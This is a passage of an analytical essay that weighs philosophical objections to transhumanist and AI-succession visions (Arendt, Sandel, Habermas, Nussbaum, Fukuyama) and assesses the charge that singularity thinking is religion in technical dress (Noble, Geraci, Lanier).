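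Torres also considers the reply that people reject these futures only because they haven't heard the case for them, and finds it highly dubious. Quinnipiac's March poll offers little support for the reply. Among people who felt they knew a great deal about AI, 12% were very excited about it and 50% were very concerned. Among those who felt they knew hardly anything, the figures were 3% and 31%.

Those figures rely on people's own judgement of what they know, which the Rutgers researchers found to be unreliable. Among daily users of AI, 82% thought they understood the basics, but on average they correctly judged the accuracy of 49% of 12 statements about AI, compared with 48% for everybody. Work experience may be a better measure of exposure, and it gives a similar result. In the YouGov survey about technology and extinction, 43% of people who had ever worked in the technology industry were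 concerned that a technology would end the human race, compared with 41% of the whole public.

Shiller and Sutton both want any succession by machines to be voluntary. A majority of voters in the United States oppose even building them, so that condition would currently rule out succession there.

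## The charge that these visions seek to escape human nature

Some people would refuse a brain chip even if it were safe and free, because they think that anyone who wants one is trying to stop being human. Philosophers have made versions of this charge since the 1950s.

The charge conflates a claim about motives with several claims about harm. People's reasons for wanting a technology don't determine whether it is harmful. The claims about harm also concern different technologies. Several of the best-known critics were writing about genetic engineering, and an argument against editing embryos may not apply to machines that replace all humans.

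### Rebellion and shame

When the Soviet Union launched the first artificial satellite in 1957, an American reporter welcomed it as the first "step toward escape from men's imprisonment to the earth". The German-American philosopher Hannah Arendt found this remark extraordinary. In *The Human Condition* (1958), she wrote that Christians had called the earth a vale of tears and philosophers had called the body a prison, but she thought nobody had ever regarded the earth as a prison for human bodies. She saw the same wish to escape in attempts to create life in a test tube and to breed superior humans, and suspected that it also lay behind the hope of living far beyond a hundred. The future man whom scientists were promising seemed to her to be in "rebellion against human existence as it has been given" and to want to exchange it for something he had made himself.

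She reasons that people receive the basic conditions of their lives, such as birth, death and a planet with air to breathe, and that science may soon let them exchange these for conditions of their own making. Because science can't determine whether they should, she calls the choice "a political question of the first order", too important to leave to professional scientists or professional politicians. She never argues that the exchange would be wrong, so her position is milder than the charge her readers often take from her. Her argument applies mainly to the idea of transforming humans.

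In a less famous passage of the same prologue, Arendt wrote that scientists increasingly state their truths in mathematics that nobody can put into ordinary speech. If people can do things that they can't think or talk about, she warned, they will need machines to think and speak for them, and will become slaves of their own know-how. This could happen even if nobody disliked being human. Arendt believed that politics depends on speech, so people who can't discuss what they are doing can't govern it.

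The desire to rebel against human existence as given is a less distinctive motive than it sounds. She admits that the wish to be free of toil is as old as recorded history. Smallpox was also part of existence as given, and the doctors who eradicated it weren't repudiating human life. Anyone who objects to this rebellion still has to say which parts of existence as given deserve to stay.

Günther Anders, Arendt's first husband, described a different feeling in *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (roughly "the obsolescence of the human being", 1956). In 1942 he had visited a technical exhibition in California with a friend who lowered his eyes before the machines and hid his hands behind his back. Anders called this feeling "Promethean shame", after the Titan who stole fire for humanity.

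He argued that engineers design each machine for its task and bring out a better model when they can, whereas people live in bodies that nobody designed and that have hardly changed since the Stone Age. People who admire machines begin to judge themselves as products, and find themselves bad ones, so they become ashamed of having been born instead of made and try to adapt themselves to the machines. They also envy how products survive through identical replacements, as when someone changes a burnt-out light bulb, because people can't be replaced that way. Mind uploading would remove this disadvantage, since an upload could keep backup copies.

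So Anders offers a motive both for transforming humans and for welcoming their replacement, because a person who thinks humans are an obsolete model has a reason to prefer the new one. On his account, successionism would come from embarrassment, while Jan Kulveit more recently hypothesized that it relieves guilt. Neither explanation shows that successionism is false. The shame looks like a mistake when people judge themselves by a task suited to machines, since hardly anyone minds that a crane can lift more than they can. It is harder to dismiss when machines prove theorems that mathematicians had worked on for decades.

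### The drive to mastery

The American philosopher Michael Sandel (2004), in *The Case Against Perfection*, begins by rejecting two popular objections to genetic enhancement. The first is that it gives athletes an unfair advantage. Sandel answers that some athletes have always had better genes than others. The second is that parents who choose a child's genes take away the child's freedom. He answers that no child chooses its own genes, and that this objection can't explain why people are uneasy about adults who enhance themselves.

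His own argument has four steps:

1. Our talents are not wholly our own doing. In this sense they are gifts, whether or not anybody gave them.
2. Remembering this keeps people humble, spares them blame for what they couldn't choose, and gives the lucky a reason to share with the unlucky.
3. Enhancement expresses and encourages a "drive to mastery", an attitude that treats talents as things to order.
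4. A society that enhances people routinely will therefore become less humble and less generous, and will blame people for more.

A basketball coach can now blame a player who misses a rebound for standing in the wrong place, but if enhancement were available, the coach might blame him for being too short. Sandel's example for solidarity is insurance. Suppose ten people in a hundred will fall ill, at a cost of $50,000 each. While nobody knows which ten, everyone pays $5,000. If a genetic test identifies them, the other ninety can leave the scheme, and each of the ten must pay the full $50,000. Sandel fears that control over our genes would weaken our sense of shared fate, much as the test destroys the insurance.

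He calls this danger "admittedly more speculative", and he has no data on whether enhancement would make people less generous. The third step also does not fully follow from the second. A girl whose parents ordered her musical talent did no more to deserve it than a girl who got hers by chance. She owes it to her luck in having those parents, so she has the same reason to share what she earns. The argument applies better to the parents and to adults who improve themselves.

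Sandel accepts healing, which he thinks lets natural capacities flourish, but he objects to designing children. He admires parents for what the theologian William May calls "openness to the unbidden", a willingness to accept children as they come. Richard Sutton, who wants AI to choose its own goals, shows much more of this openness than an engineer who trains a model to behave well. A person could accept Sandel's whole case against designer children and still build a machine successor, as long as nobody tried to control how it turned out, though most people who worry about AI would consider that the worst way to build one.

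### Makers and made

In *The Future of Human Nature*, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (2003) is more concerned about the child than about the parents' attitude. He starts from the idea that people are moral equals when they can see themselves and one another as shaping their own lives. Parents who select enhancing genes impose their preferences on someone who can't respond. A teenager can challenge her upbringing and eventually reject much of it, but she can't do the same with her genome. Habermas concludes that genetic design creates a lasting inequality between the designer and the person designed, and that it blurs a distinction everyone relies on, between what has grown and what has been manufactured.

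He allows genetic treatment of severe disease because it prevents an evil that practically everybody would reject, so parents can assume that the child would later agree to it. They can't assume the same about a talent for the violin, which the child may not be glad to have.

Nick Bostrom (2005), in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, replies that a child with chosen genes has as much choice about her life as a child with random ones. She may have more, since health, intelligence and self-control open up more careers than they close. If later generations dislike their ancestors' choices, he argues, they will have better technology for undoing them. He also notes that people in the 1970s wrongly predicted that children born through in vitro fertilisation (IVF) would suffer terribly on learning how they were conceived.

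The IVF comparison is weaker than it looks, because the parents of the first test-tube babies did not choose their children's traits. Wienmeister (2022), in *Rereading Habermas in Times of CRISPR-cas*, also argues that critics misread Habermas when they treat his argument as a claim about causes and effects. On her reading, he needn't believe that genes determine a person's life, and evidence about contented children wouldn't refute him. This clears him of a crude mistake but makes his position harder to test. If designed children grow up happy, independent and on equal terms with everyone else, his defenders have to explain what has gone wrong.

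Habermas's argument has the narrowest scope of these. An adult who gets a brain chip is deciding about herself, so nobody else's equality is at stake. Habermas does mention chip implants and intelligent robots that oust humans, but only as examples of how people's picture of themselves might change, and he wonders whether such visions come from "a feverish imagination". If AI systems ever become persons, his argument would apply to them with some force, because an engineer who sets a machine's goals before it exists controls it more thoroughly than parents could control a child they designed. That is a reason not to make machine persons, but it does little to show that humans should stay in power, and with a superintelligence the inequality would soon be reversed.

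### The shared basis of rights

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) that enhancement threatens democracy. In the passage that Bostrom quotes, he claims that all human beings share something unique, which he calls Factor X, that places them morally above the rest of nature. He thinks it depends on the whole human combination of reason, emotion and consciousness rather than on a single ability such as reason or language. In his view, equal rights rest on everybody having Factor X. If biotechnology changed that combination in only some people, they would no longer share a basis for equal rights with everyone else, and they might claim more rights for themselves.

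Fukuyama's worry applies less if everyone changes together, since they will still have something in common, or if humans die out, since none will be left to lose their rights. It is most serious when altered and unaltered people live side by side, or when humans live on under machines that consider themselves superior. His argument therefore covers a handover to machines as directly as it covers genetic changes, although he was mostly writing about biotechnology.

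Bostrom distinguishes dignity as moral status, a being's right to basic respect, from dignity as excellence of character. He thinks posthumans could have both without taking either from us. Western societies have extended full moral status to men without property, to women and to non-white people, and those who already had it did not lose it. The philosopher Allen Buchanan added in 2009 that moral status probably has a threshold. Any being that can reason about what it owes to others counts as a person, and being cleverer doesn't make it more of one. Albert Einstein, for example, had no more right to life than his neighbours. But Buchanan accepted that enhanced people might ignore this and treat unenhanced people badly.

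On that practical danger, Bostrom points out that the tallest 90% of the population could band together and enslave the shortest tenth, but don't because laws and institutions hold societies of unequal people together. The comparison works for modest enhancements, but short people are safe partly because no group of tall people can outwit the courts, the police and everybody else at once. Bostrom makes an exception for beings so capable that a few of them could take over the planet, and says that whoever creates one must first ensure that it has humane inclinations. That exception matters more here than his general argument, because supersession means that somebody else becomes the most powerful. Whether a superintelligence would respect our rights depends on whether alignment works, which a better theory of dignity won't settle.

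### Goods that depend on limits

In Homer's *Odyssey*, the goddess Calypso offers Odysseus a life without old age or death if he will stay with her. He prefers to go home to a wife who will grow old. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum defends his choice in her essay "Transcending Humanity" (1990).

Nussbaum argues that many of the things people value most are responses to human limits. Courage requires having something to lose, and a god who can't die or suffer lasting injury has little to lose. Nobody would admire a sprinter who could be anywhere at will. Friends and lovers matter to each other partly because they need help, have limited time and can't replace one another. A being without these limits could not have the same goods, so someone who wishes to lose every limit is wishing for a life without much of what they now care about. She objects to the wish to leave human life for another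 kind of life altogether, not to striving to do better within it.

This is probably the best argument against radical transformation for a person's own benefit. An upload with a thousand backup copies could not risk its life for a friend the way a firefighter does. The argument applies less clearly when the limits only loosen, because somebody who never aged could still drown, fail at their work or lose the person they loved.

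Nussbaum's argument counts against the claim that machines could have everything worth having in a human life and none of the vulnerability, though it doesn't show that machine lives would be bad, since machines might have goods of their own. Derek Shiller answered that designers could include exactly as much hardship as is good for the creatures. If Nussbaum is right, they would have to include a lot of hardship, and the advantage of replacing us would shrink.

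Transhumanists answer that the gains could outweigh the losses. The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* quotes Bostrom's description of a posthuman who celebrates a 170th birthday feeling stronger than ever and has invented art forms that depend on new senses. Nobody alive can judge how good that art would be. That is a reason to let volunteers try such changes if they can reverse them and report on the experience, since an irreversible change is a much larger gamble.

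### Why "human nature" settles little

Some critics appeal to human nature more directly. Bostrom also quotes the bioethicist Leon Kass, who observed that turning a man into a cockroach would be dehumanising and suggested that turning him into more than a man might be so too. Bostrom replies that nature also gives us cancer and dementia, and that our own nature is a source of murder, rape and genocide.

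Buchanan makes the same point more systematically. He argues that human nature contains cruelty as well as affection, so changing it is not wrong in itself. People can't have learnt that affection is better than cruelty just by examining human nature, which includes both, so they would not lose their ability to judge what is good just because their nature changed. He concludes that talk of human nature tends to obscure the debate, and that people should discuss the particular benefits and harms instead.

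He leaves room for caution about side effects. Traits may be linked, so that a drug which made people less angry might also make them less willing to protest against injustice. Researchers would have to check this one trait at a time. Buchanan's argument is very strong against Kass and weaker against Habermas or Nussbaum, since neither claims that something is good because it is natural. They name particular goods, equality in one case and courage and love in the other, and say what would threaten them.

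Defenders of enhancement often add that humans have always altered themselves. Bostrom lists reading, clothes, cities and a life expectancy three times as long as in the Pleistocene, and thinks a hunter-gatherer might already consider us posthuman. These examples show that not every artificial change makes people less human. They are much weaker evidence that the next change will be harmless, since humans have also always fought wars. They also don't support replacing humans, because a newly built AI system that displaces humans is not humans altering themselves.

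His figure for life expectancy is also a weaker precedent than it seems, because a drug that raised the upper limit of the human lifespan would be something new. Life expectancy is an average, and most of the increase comes from fewer children dying young. Hunter-gatherers who reached adulthood quite often lived to 70.

### A drug that doubles healthy life

Suppose a company invents a safe pill that slows ageing, so that people typically live to 160 instead of 80 and spend no more years in poor health than they do now. Both sides have written about something like it.

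Defenders of life extension point first to the deaths it could prevent. About 170,000 people die worldwide every day, most of them from diseases that become common with age. If adults should be free to decide what happens to their own bodies, as Bostrom believes, a government would need a very good reason to withhold a pill that slowed ageing.

Arendt suspected that the hope for such a long life comes from a wish to escape the human condition. That might describe some users, but probably not someone who wants to see her grandchildren grow up, and the pill would work equally well for both. Her claim that such choices belong to politics is more useful, because the pill would affect people who never took it. With 130 million births a year, the world's population settles at 10.4 billion if nearly everyone lives to 80, and at 20.8 billion if nearly everyone lives to 160. To keep it at the lower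 figure, people would have to halve the number of births, and the share of the population under 20 would fall from a quarter to an eighth. Arendt also argues that every birth brings someone who can begin something new. On her view, a world with half as many newcomers would have lost something important, even if everyone's motives were good.

Sandel says that everybody would welcome a gene therapy to reverse the muscle loss of old age. He thinks a drug against ordinary age-related memory loss would "straddle the line between remedy and enhancement". A pill that slowed aging would do for the whole body what those treatments do for muscles and memory. The same pill could prevent a patient's stroke at 70, which is a remedy, and keep the patient playing tennis at 130, which is presumably an enhancement. Sandel could reply that the spirit in which people take the pill is what matters, but regulators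 can't approve a drug only for patients who take it with gratitude.

If adults take the pill, Habermas has little to object to. He notes that people's wish to run their own lives goes together with the goals of better health and longer life. But to justify building an inheritable version into an embryo's genes, parents would have to assume that their child would reject an ordinary lifespan as an extreme evil. They could hardly assume that, since most Americans in the 2013 Pew survey said they wouldn't want treatment that let them live to 120. Bostrom would reply that a descendant who wanted a shorter life could easily arrange one. That is true, but it is a grim answer to a child who feels that her parents chose wrongly.

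Fukuyama's worry depends on the price of the pill. If only the rich could afford it, they would have more time to get richer. At 3% a year above inflation, $10,000 grows to about $33,000 in forty years and $192,000 in a hundred. A small class that lived twice as long and owned most of the wealth might well come to think of itself as a different kind of being. The obvious remedy is to give the pill to everybody, perhaps with higher taxes on inheritance and fixed terms for judges and heads of government.

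Nussbaum's argument barely applies to extending life to 160, because people would still grow old, take risks and lose their friends. It would apply to a treatment that abolished death, if one were possible.

The strongest objections in this case concern births, wealth and how long people keep power, and critics can make all of them without mentioning human nature. The pill also wouldn't by itself cause humans to be superseded, since someone who lives to 160 is still human.

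### The dispute in 2026

In May 2026, people who call themselves humanists attacked the idea of a fixed human nature. Pope Leo XIV had just signed *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical, or letter on Catholic teaching. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), a notice published with it on 25 May, gives its subject as "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". The signing date, 15 May, was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which an earlier Pope Leo addressed the treatment of workers in the industrial age.

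Sigal Samuel quoted one sentence of it in her Vox article on successionism, published three days later. In that sentence, the Pope writes that new forms of dehumanisation threaten human dignity, and that people have a "pressing duty to remain profoundly human". Samuel takes this as an example of the most common response to AI among those who side with humanity. That response values only humans as they are now, and accepts technology that cures disease but not technology that augments the species. She thinks it is an inadequate guide because humans have never stayed the same. Farming changed the shape of our jaws, and algorithms are changing our attention.

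The sentence she quotes could be about how people behave rather than their biology. A manager who lets software dismiss the staff and never speaks to them has failed to remain profoundly human in an ordinary sense, though nobody has altered anyone's body. On this reading, the duty applies more to a handover to machines than to enhancement.

Samuel's article also quotes the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who calls the older view "the naive version of humanism". She said this in an interview with Samuel, Vox's *How to fall in love with humanity again* (2026), which appeared eight days before the Vatican released the encyclical, so she wasn't answering the Pope. Vallor rejects the idea of "a blueprint for what a human is" that technology leads us away from. She borrows the term "autofabrication", or self-making, from the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset. She thinks that if anything is unique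 to humans, it is having to get up in the morning and decide whether to live differently or keep the promises they have made.

She is just as critical of people who look down on humanity. In her view, they correctly reject older humanists' treatment of animals as mere tools, but wrongly infer that humans don't matter either. She blames the appeal of such views on loneliness, exhaustion and the breakdown of institutions that used to help people trust one another. That may explain why more people now find these ideas attractive, but it explains less about where the ideas came from, since J. D. Bernal and Hans Moravec had them before social media existed, and many lonely people don't want to upload their minds.

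Vallor says her humanism allows for people sharing the planet with many new kinds of minds. She doesn't know whether a machine mind is possible, but sees no principled reason to rule it out. She resents companies selling language models "disguised as minds". She would also like philosophers to put aside the universal point of view for a while and attend to care, solidarity and repair. She says survival is already a positive future for a species under threat.

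Samuel wants more than survival, and told Vallor that people hunger for a story about making things better than ever before, and she could be excited by a future that included animals, augmented humans and conscious AIs. In her article she calls for a new humanism that would define what we want our species to become, based on the idea that value is always value to someone, and that humans are "valuable to us". This is close to Bernard Williams's defence of partiality towards humans, and it is also a reply to successionists who appeal to the cosmos. But it doesn't settle which changes people should accept, since a person can value humanity and want a brain chip.

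Vallor's idea of self-making suggests a test, though she doesn't put it this way. People could accept changes that leave them able to keep choosing how to live, and refuse those that don't. Spectacles and the longevity pill pass easily. Mass uploading within a few years fails if nobody can undo it. A permanent handover of power to machines also fails, but it might leave human bodies unchanged, in which case a critic who cares only about preserving human biology would have no objection. A humanism based on choice is therefore more useful than one based on a fixed human nature for deciding whether machines should supersede us. It still has difficulty with a population that freely chooses to hand over power permanently.

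### Who wants to escape?

Sarah Bakewell, a historian of humanism, complains in *On Posthumanism, Transhumanism, and What it Actually Means to Be “Human”* that posthumanism and transhumanism both see present humanity as "something transitional or wrong". According to Meilaender, Haught and colleagues, the critic Adam Kirsch argues in *The Revolt Against Humanity* (2023) that transhumanists and radical environmentalists both welcome the end of humanity's reign. In *The penalty of Adams* (2026), a review of Kirsch's book and one other, Milan Ćirković calls the pairing of these two groups a "false symmetry".

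Bakewell's "or" joins two different attitudes, seeing the present human condition as transitional and seeing it as a trap. Parents know childhood is transitional and don't think anything is wrong with children. A transhumanist can likewise be fond of humanity and expect it to turn into something else. The charge of wanting to escape fits only people who think the present condition is a trap.

Some of these visions clearly do seek to escape human nature. The futurist F. M. Esfandiary changed his name to FM-2030 because he hoped to celebrate his hundredth birthday that year, though he died of cancer in 2000. In a 1973 manifesto, which Thomas quotes, he wrote that people like him "accept no human predicament as permanent". Max More, who founded extropianism, disliked the word "utopia" because it suggested a perfect and finished state, and preferred endless progress. But he too wanted to overcome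 the "natural, but harmful, confining qualities" that people get from biology, culture and environment. The word "harmful" implies that he would keep the qualities that do no harm.

The table compares them with others whose views are on record.

| Who | What they want | Does "escape" describe it? |
|---|---|---|
| FM-2030, Max More | An end to fixed human limits | Yes |
| Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec | Minds that outgrow the biological body | Yes, though both want to keep much of what the minds contain |
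| Nick Land | An end to the belief that humans are central | No, because he doesn't expect anything human to get away |
| Richard Sutton | Successors more intelligent than us | Not obviously, since the successors are other beings |
| Vitalik Buterin, and Sam Altman in 2017 | Merger with machines, to avoid losing to them | Only in its effect |
| Dario Amodei | Cures, growth and lives of about 150 years | Only if a much longer life counts |
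| Marc Andreessen | Wealth and faster invention, with humans as masters | No |
| Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams | Machines that let people work less | No |
| Mustafa Suleyman | Powerful tools that stay under control | No |

Buterin and Altman show that people's motives don't reliably predict how much their plans would change humanity. Both proposed merging with machines because they feared what would happen to humans who didn't. They might be content to stay as they are if they thought it was safe, yet their plan would change humanity far more than Amodei's.

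Amodei is harder to classify. Palladium's *The Rival Theologies of Artificial Intelligence* discusses his hopes for longevity under the heading of a "humanism beyond humanity". He wants to escape human nature by Arendt's standard, since she drew the line at a lifespan of a hundred years, but probably not by Nussbaum's, because people who live to 150 still die and he wants them to spend the time on recognisably human things.

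The people at the bottom of the table want only wealth, speed or leisure, so the charge that they seek to escape human nature doesn't apply to them. Arendt's separate warning does, because it concerns people who want to escape only from work. She expected automation to free people from labour within a few decades, which earlier ages had only dreamt of. But she thought modern societies had come to value little except labour, so that even presidents and prime ministers regarded their offices as jobs. She wrote that "surely, nothing could be worse" than for people to gain the leisure they had always wished for after forgetting why they had wanted it.

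## The charge that these visions are religion in technical dress

Long before computers, many Jews and Christians hoped that God would soon create a new world without suffering or death. Some critics think that people who expect a singularity, or who want to upload their minds, have kept this hope but replaced God with machines. A few conclude from this that the forecasts are false, which is much harder to show.

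### Noble's thousand years

The American historian David Noble made the broadest version of the charge in *The Religion of Technology* (1997). He argued that Western technology and Christianity developed together and that religious belief still runs through engineers' work, not just that engineers revere their machines. He says he means this "literally and historically" in a passage quoted in The Frailest Thing's *Algorithms Who Art in Apps, Hallowed Be Thy Code*.

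Stalder's review, *The Religion of Technology*, summarises Noble's history. In the ninth century the philosopher John Scotus Erigena called the practical arts "man's links with the Divine". He believed that Adam had known everything before the Fall, and that people could recover some of that knowledge by working on nature instead of withdrawing from the world. Noble follows the idea through medieval brotherhoods, Francis Bacon and Isaac Newton to the American space programme, where Buzz Aldrin took communion on the Moon. In his chapter on AI, Noble finds the same longing in researchers from George Boole to Hans Moravec, who hoped for a mind without a body. He concludes that these technologies have failed to meet basic human needs because their makers were trying to transcend those needs.

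Noble shows that many inventors were devout, but it is less clear that their faith caused the inventions. Metanexus' *Review of David F. Nobles’ “The Religion of Technology”* suggests that people wanted better tools anyway and justified them by appealing to whatever their culture respected, which in Europe was Christianity. Aldrin was a Presbyterian who taught Sunday school, so he might have prayed before any dangerous journey. The Cold War explains why Congress paid for the rocket much better than religion does. Stalder adds that Noble treats all strands of Christianity as alike, which makes it hard to judge how much this one belief mattered.

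### Geraci's comparison, element by element

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, makes a narrower claim about a few popular books. *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci 2008) identifies three features of early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world: people feel alienated from the present world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to live there in purified bodies. In 2010 he expanded the paper into a book with the same main title and, in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci 2010), also matched these features to particular pages of Moravec and Ray Kurzweil.

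| Element | Ancient apocalypses | Moravec or Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| A corrupt present | Evil powers make good people suffer | Moravec: the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" is the worst part of dying |
| A coming break | God will soon defeat evil, as he always planned | Kurzweil: exponential progress leads to a singularity in 2045 |
| Escape from the body | The saved receive glorified, angelic bodies | Kurzweil: in a virtual environment "a virtual body will do just fine" |
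| Immortality for the saved | They live for ever in God's kingdom | Moravec: "With enough dispersed copies, our permanent death would be unlikely" |

Moravec and Kurzweil also think future minds could simulate the dead closely enough to bring them back. Kurzweil has called his work a "spiritual quest", so the books Geraci interprets as religious raise the subject themselves.

Still, each parallel with religion is imperfect. Moravec and Kurzweil complain that people have poor memories and short lives, not that they have sinned, so their visions contain nothing to forgive and, as The Frailest Thing points out, no final judgement.

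The parallel of a coming break is weak for Kurzweil in particular, because the curve he describes has been rising since before humans existed. His singularity also depends on people, unlike God's plan in the Book of Revelation, and wouldn't arrive if everyone stopped making computer chips.

Most Christian churches teach that God will raise the body from the dead, so the wish to live without a body is closer to Plato's thought than to Christian doctrine. Not all of the writers Geraci discusses share that wish. Kevin Warwick, a British engineer, expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies.

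Immortality would also go to different people. In Christianity, faith or God's grace decides who is saved. Noble thought that money would decide who benefited from technology. If so, a rich person who had always rejected the idea of the singularity could upload their mind as easily as a believer.

Geraci accepts that Western robotics research doesn't depend on any of these promises. When he visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims. In his survey of robotics enthusiasts, 30% had read at least one of the books. These findings fit Noble's larger claim, that religion drives the engineering, less well than the claim that the popular books are religious in form.

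### Lanier's "cybernetic totalism"

Jaron Lanier attacked the same ideas from inside the computer industry. Lanier (2000), in *One Half a Manifesto*, gave the name "cybernetic totalism" to six beliefs that he found among his friends and colleagues:

1. Patterns of information are the best way to understand reality.
2. People are nothing more than such patterns.
3. Subjective experience doesn't exist, or doesn't matter.
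4. Something like Darwin's theory explains all creativity and culture.
5. Computers will improve in quality as well as speed, because chips keep getting faster.
6. Very soon, perhaps around 2020, computers will overwhelm people and remake life and matter.

Lanier called the sixth belief an eschatology, a doctrine about the end of the world, and compared attempts to prove that computers could be conscious with attempts to prove that God exists. He acknowledged that everyone has to decide which beings deserve empathy, that this decision is partly a matter of faith, and that his own faith excluded computers.

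His list is useful because a person can hold some of the beliefs without the others. Mind uploading requires the second, that a person is a pattern, because otherwise the copy would not be the same person. A singularity in which machines leave humans behind doesn't require that belief, but it does depend on something like the fifth. Lanier objected to the fifth on technical grounds. He argued that software was brittle and grew slower and more bloated as chips improved, and he joked that the future would be "a planet of helpdesks". He said his old laptop had taken an hour to index its files, while his much faster new one needed all night.

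### A church and a "meta-religion"

In 2015 Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who worked on self-driving cars at Google, founded a church called Way of the Future. Epstein, in *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, quotes its stated purpose as "the realization, acceptance, and worship of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". In *Inside Artificial Intelligence's First Church* (2017), Levandowski told *WIRED* that he founded the church because he expected a superintelligence to look after the planet better than people do, and to favour those who had helped it to power. "Do you want to be a pet or livestock?" he asked. Samuel Butler had compared future humans to domestic animals in 1863, but he didn't suggest that they worship the machines.

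Levandowski's church was preparing for machines to take over from humans and hoped to be on good terms with them. It attracted a lot of press attention but little power. Axios' *Anthony Levandowski's Church of AI has shut down* (2021) reports that it dissolved at the end of 2020. He revived it in 2023, and Religion Watch's *On/File* (2023) cites a report that it had a couple of thousand followers. Even if that number is right, it is very weak evidence of what other people who work on AI believe.

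Guillaume Verdon's remarks about e/acc are harder to interpret. Posting as Beff Jezos, he has called it "a meta-religion" and "a form of spirituality", but also "a memetic optimism virus" and "not a cult", according to Forbes' *Who Is BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite's 'E/Acc' Movement?*. Some of this is surely a joke. The founders give better evidence that e/acc has a religious side in their *Notes*, where they ask people to have faith in a process and follow the will of the universe.

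### What the comparison can do

Critics use the comparison with religion to explain why people find these ideas attractive, to predict how believers will behave, and to refute the ideas. It explains the attraction fairly well. Somebody who has no church but is afraid of dying, or wants their work to matter on a cosmic scale, can find comfort in Kurzweil's books. Geraci, borrowing a term from the historian David Chidester, calls this kind of transhumanism an "authentic fake", meaning that it gives people real community and purpose whether or not its promises are true. In the *Washington Post* opinion piece *Silicon Valley has embraced a strange new faith*, Shullenberger (2026) recalls that Eliezer Yudkowsky, as a teenager, called the pursuit of superintelligence "the Interim Meaning of Life".

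But people don't need Christianity to want to live for ever. Chinese emperors swallowed mercury in the hope of immortality. Religion and uploading may have arisen separately, and both may appeal to people because death frightens them. Geraci's best evidence that religious background matters comes from Japan, where Shinto priests performed rituals when factories installed their first robots, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature. Japanese writers could find something sacred in robots without expecting to become robots themselves. Japan is only one country, though, and Geraci says researchers know almost nothing about how religion affects attitudes to robots in India, for example.

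Predictions based on the comparison with religion have a mixed record. Geraci expected Kurzweil's influence to grow whether or not a singularity ever came. He noted that Congress had invited Kurzweil to speak in support of a nanotechnology bill, and that more than 1,200 people had applied for 40 places on the first graduate programme at Kurzweil's Singularity University. Kurzweil's influence did grow, though good salesmanship without a religious message might have had the same effect. Noble thought that these hopes made technologists blind to the harm they do. Yet some of the firmest believers in superintelligence, including Yudkowsky, have spent decades warning that it could kill everyone. A defender of Noble can answer that prophets have always issued warnings, but if the comparison is consistent with both recklessness and alarm, it isn't much help in predicting what anyone will do.

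Lanier made a more specific prediction, that people who treat technology as if it ran itself will stop taking responsibility for it. The AI company employee who told Ruxandra Teslo that nobody can stop superintelligence fits this prediction, but the 1,200 AI workers who petitioned for a slowdown don't. Lanier later argued that treating technology this way also hides who profits from it. Translators supply the examples that translation software learns from, but the profits go to whoever owns the computers. If everyone says that the translators are "helping the AI", people overlook the owners, much as ancient labourers might have believed that they were building a pyramid for a god when they were building it for an elite.

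### A prophecy can come true

In *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Thelot (2026) goes further and treats the resemblance as a reason to discount the forecasts. Thelot describes a six-stage pattern: a soiled world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to human survival, a rescue and a utopia. Warnings about superintelligence have all six. Thelot concludes that the similarities make the warnings "of less concern in the making of policy" and more interesting as a sign of ancient anxieties. The essay also mentions a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted apocalypses.

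We can't tell whether a prediction is true from whether it fits Thelot's pattern. In his novel *The World Set Free* (1914), H. G. Wells imagined "atomic bombs" that destroy the world's great cities, after which the survivors form a world government and live in peace and plenty. The plot fits the pattern closely. Atomic bombs destroyed two cities 31 years later, but the world government never came. Readers in 1914 would have had to consider physics and politics, rather than the pattern, to work out which half of the book to believe.

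The list of failed apocalypses is also a biased sample, since nobody would be left to add the one that happened.

Sounding like a prophecy might still be weak evidence against a forecast, if false forecasts sound prophetic more often than true ones. Suppose 20 out of 100 forecasts of enormous change are true, and half of the true ones and three-quarters of the false ones sound like prophecies. Then 10 true forecasts and 60 false ones sound prophetic, so a prophetic-sounding forecast has about a 14% chance of being true, compared with 20% for all the forecasts. With these invented numbers, the resemblance is a reason to ask for better evidence, but ordinary evidence about how the technology works would outweigh it.

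Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* calls the singularity a "cult", which mostly avoids the argument. The logician Selmer Bringsjord and his co-authors (2011) raised a better objection, arguing that belief in the singularity is fideistic (based on faith rather than reason or observation) and so has no place in science. If they were right about the evidence, that would be a serious problem for Kurzweil. But the comparison with religion adds nothing to the objection, which would be just as serious if Christianity had never existed.

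### Believers who deny it and believers who don't

Kurzweil rejects the charge. According to *Ray Kurzweil* (2008), a report from that year's Singularity Summit, he said that the idea "did not start from religion" but from more than 30 years of research on trends in technology. He conceded some likeness to religion, because technology in general helps people transcend their limits. His account of the idea's origin may well be true, but it doesn't explain why so many other people like it.

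Singularity Weblog's *Will the “Geek Rapture” Nonsense Ever Stop?* argues that the singularity is atheist, because science will give people the real powers that believers only imagined God to have. This argument inadvertently supports much of Geraci's comparison, because it promises the same things as religion, but from a different source.

Others don't take the charge as an insult. Cannon (2011), in *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology*, agrees that the singularity isn't itself a religion but finds it compatible with religious views. The Italian futurist Giulio Prisco accepts Geraci's description outright. His *The Cosmic Visions of the Turing Church* presents ideas for a "religion 2.0" based on mind uploading, synthetic realities and the resurrection of the dead by technology. The name "Turing Church" plays on Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, two founders of computer science,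 and on the principle that what one computer can do, another can do too, so that if a brain is a computer, its mind could in theory run on another computer.

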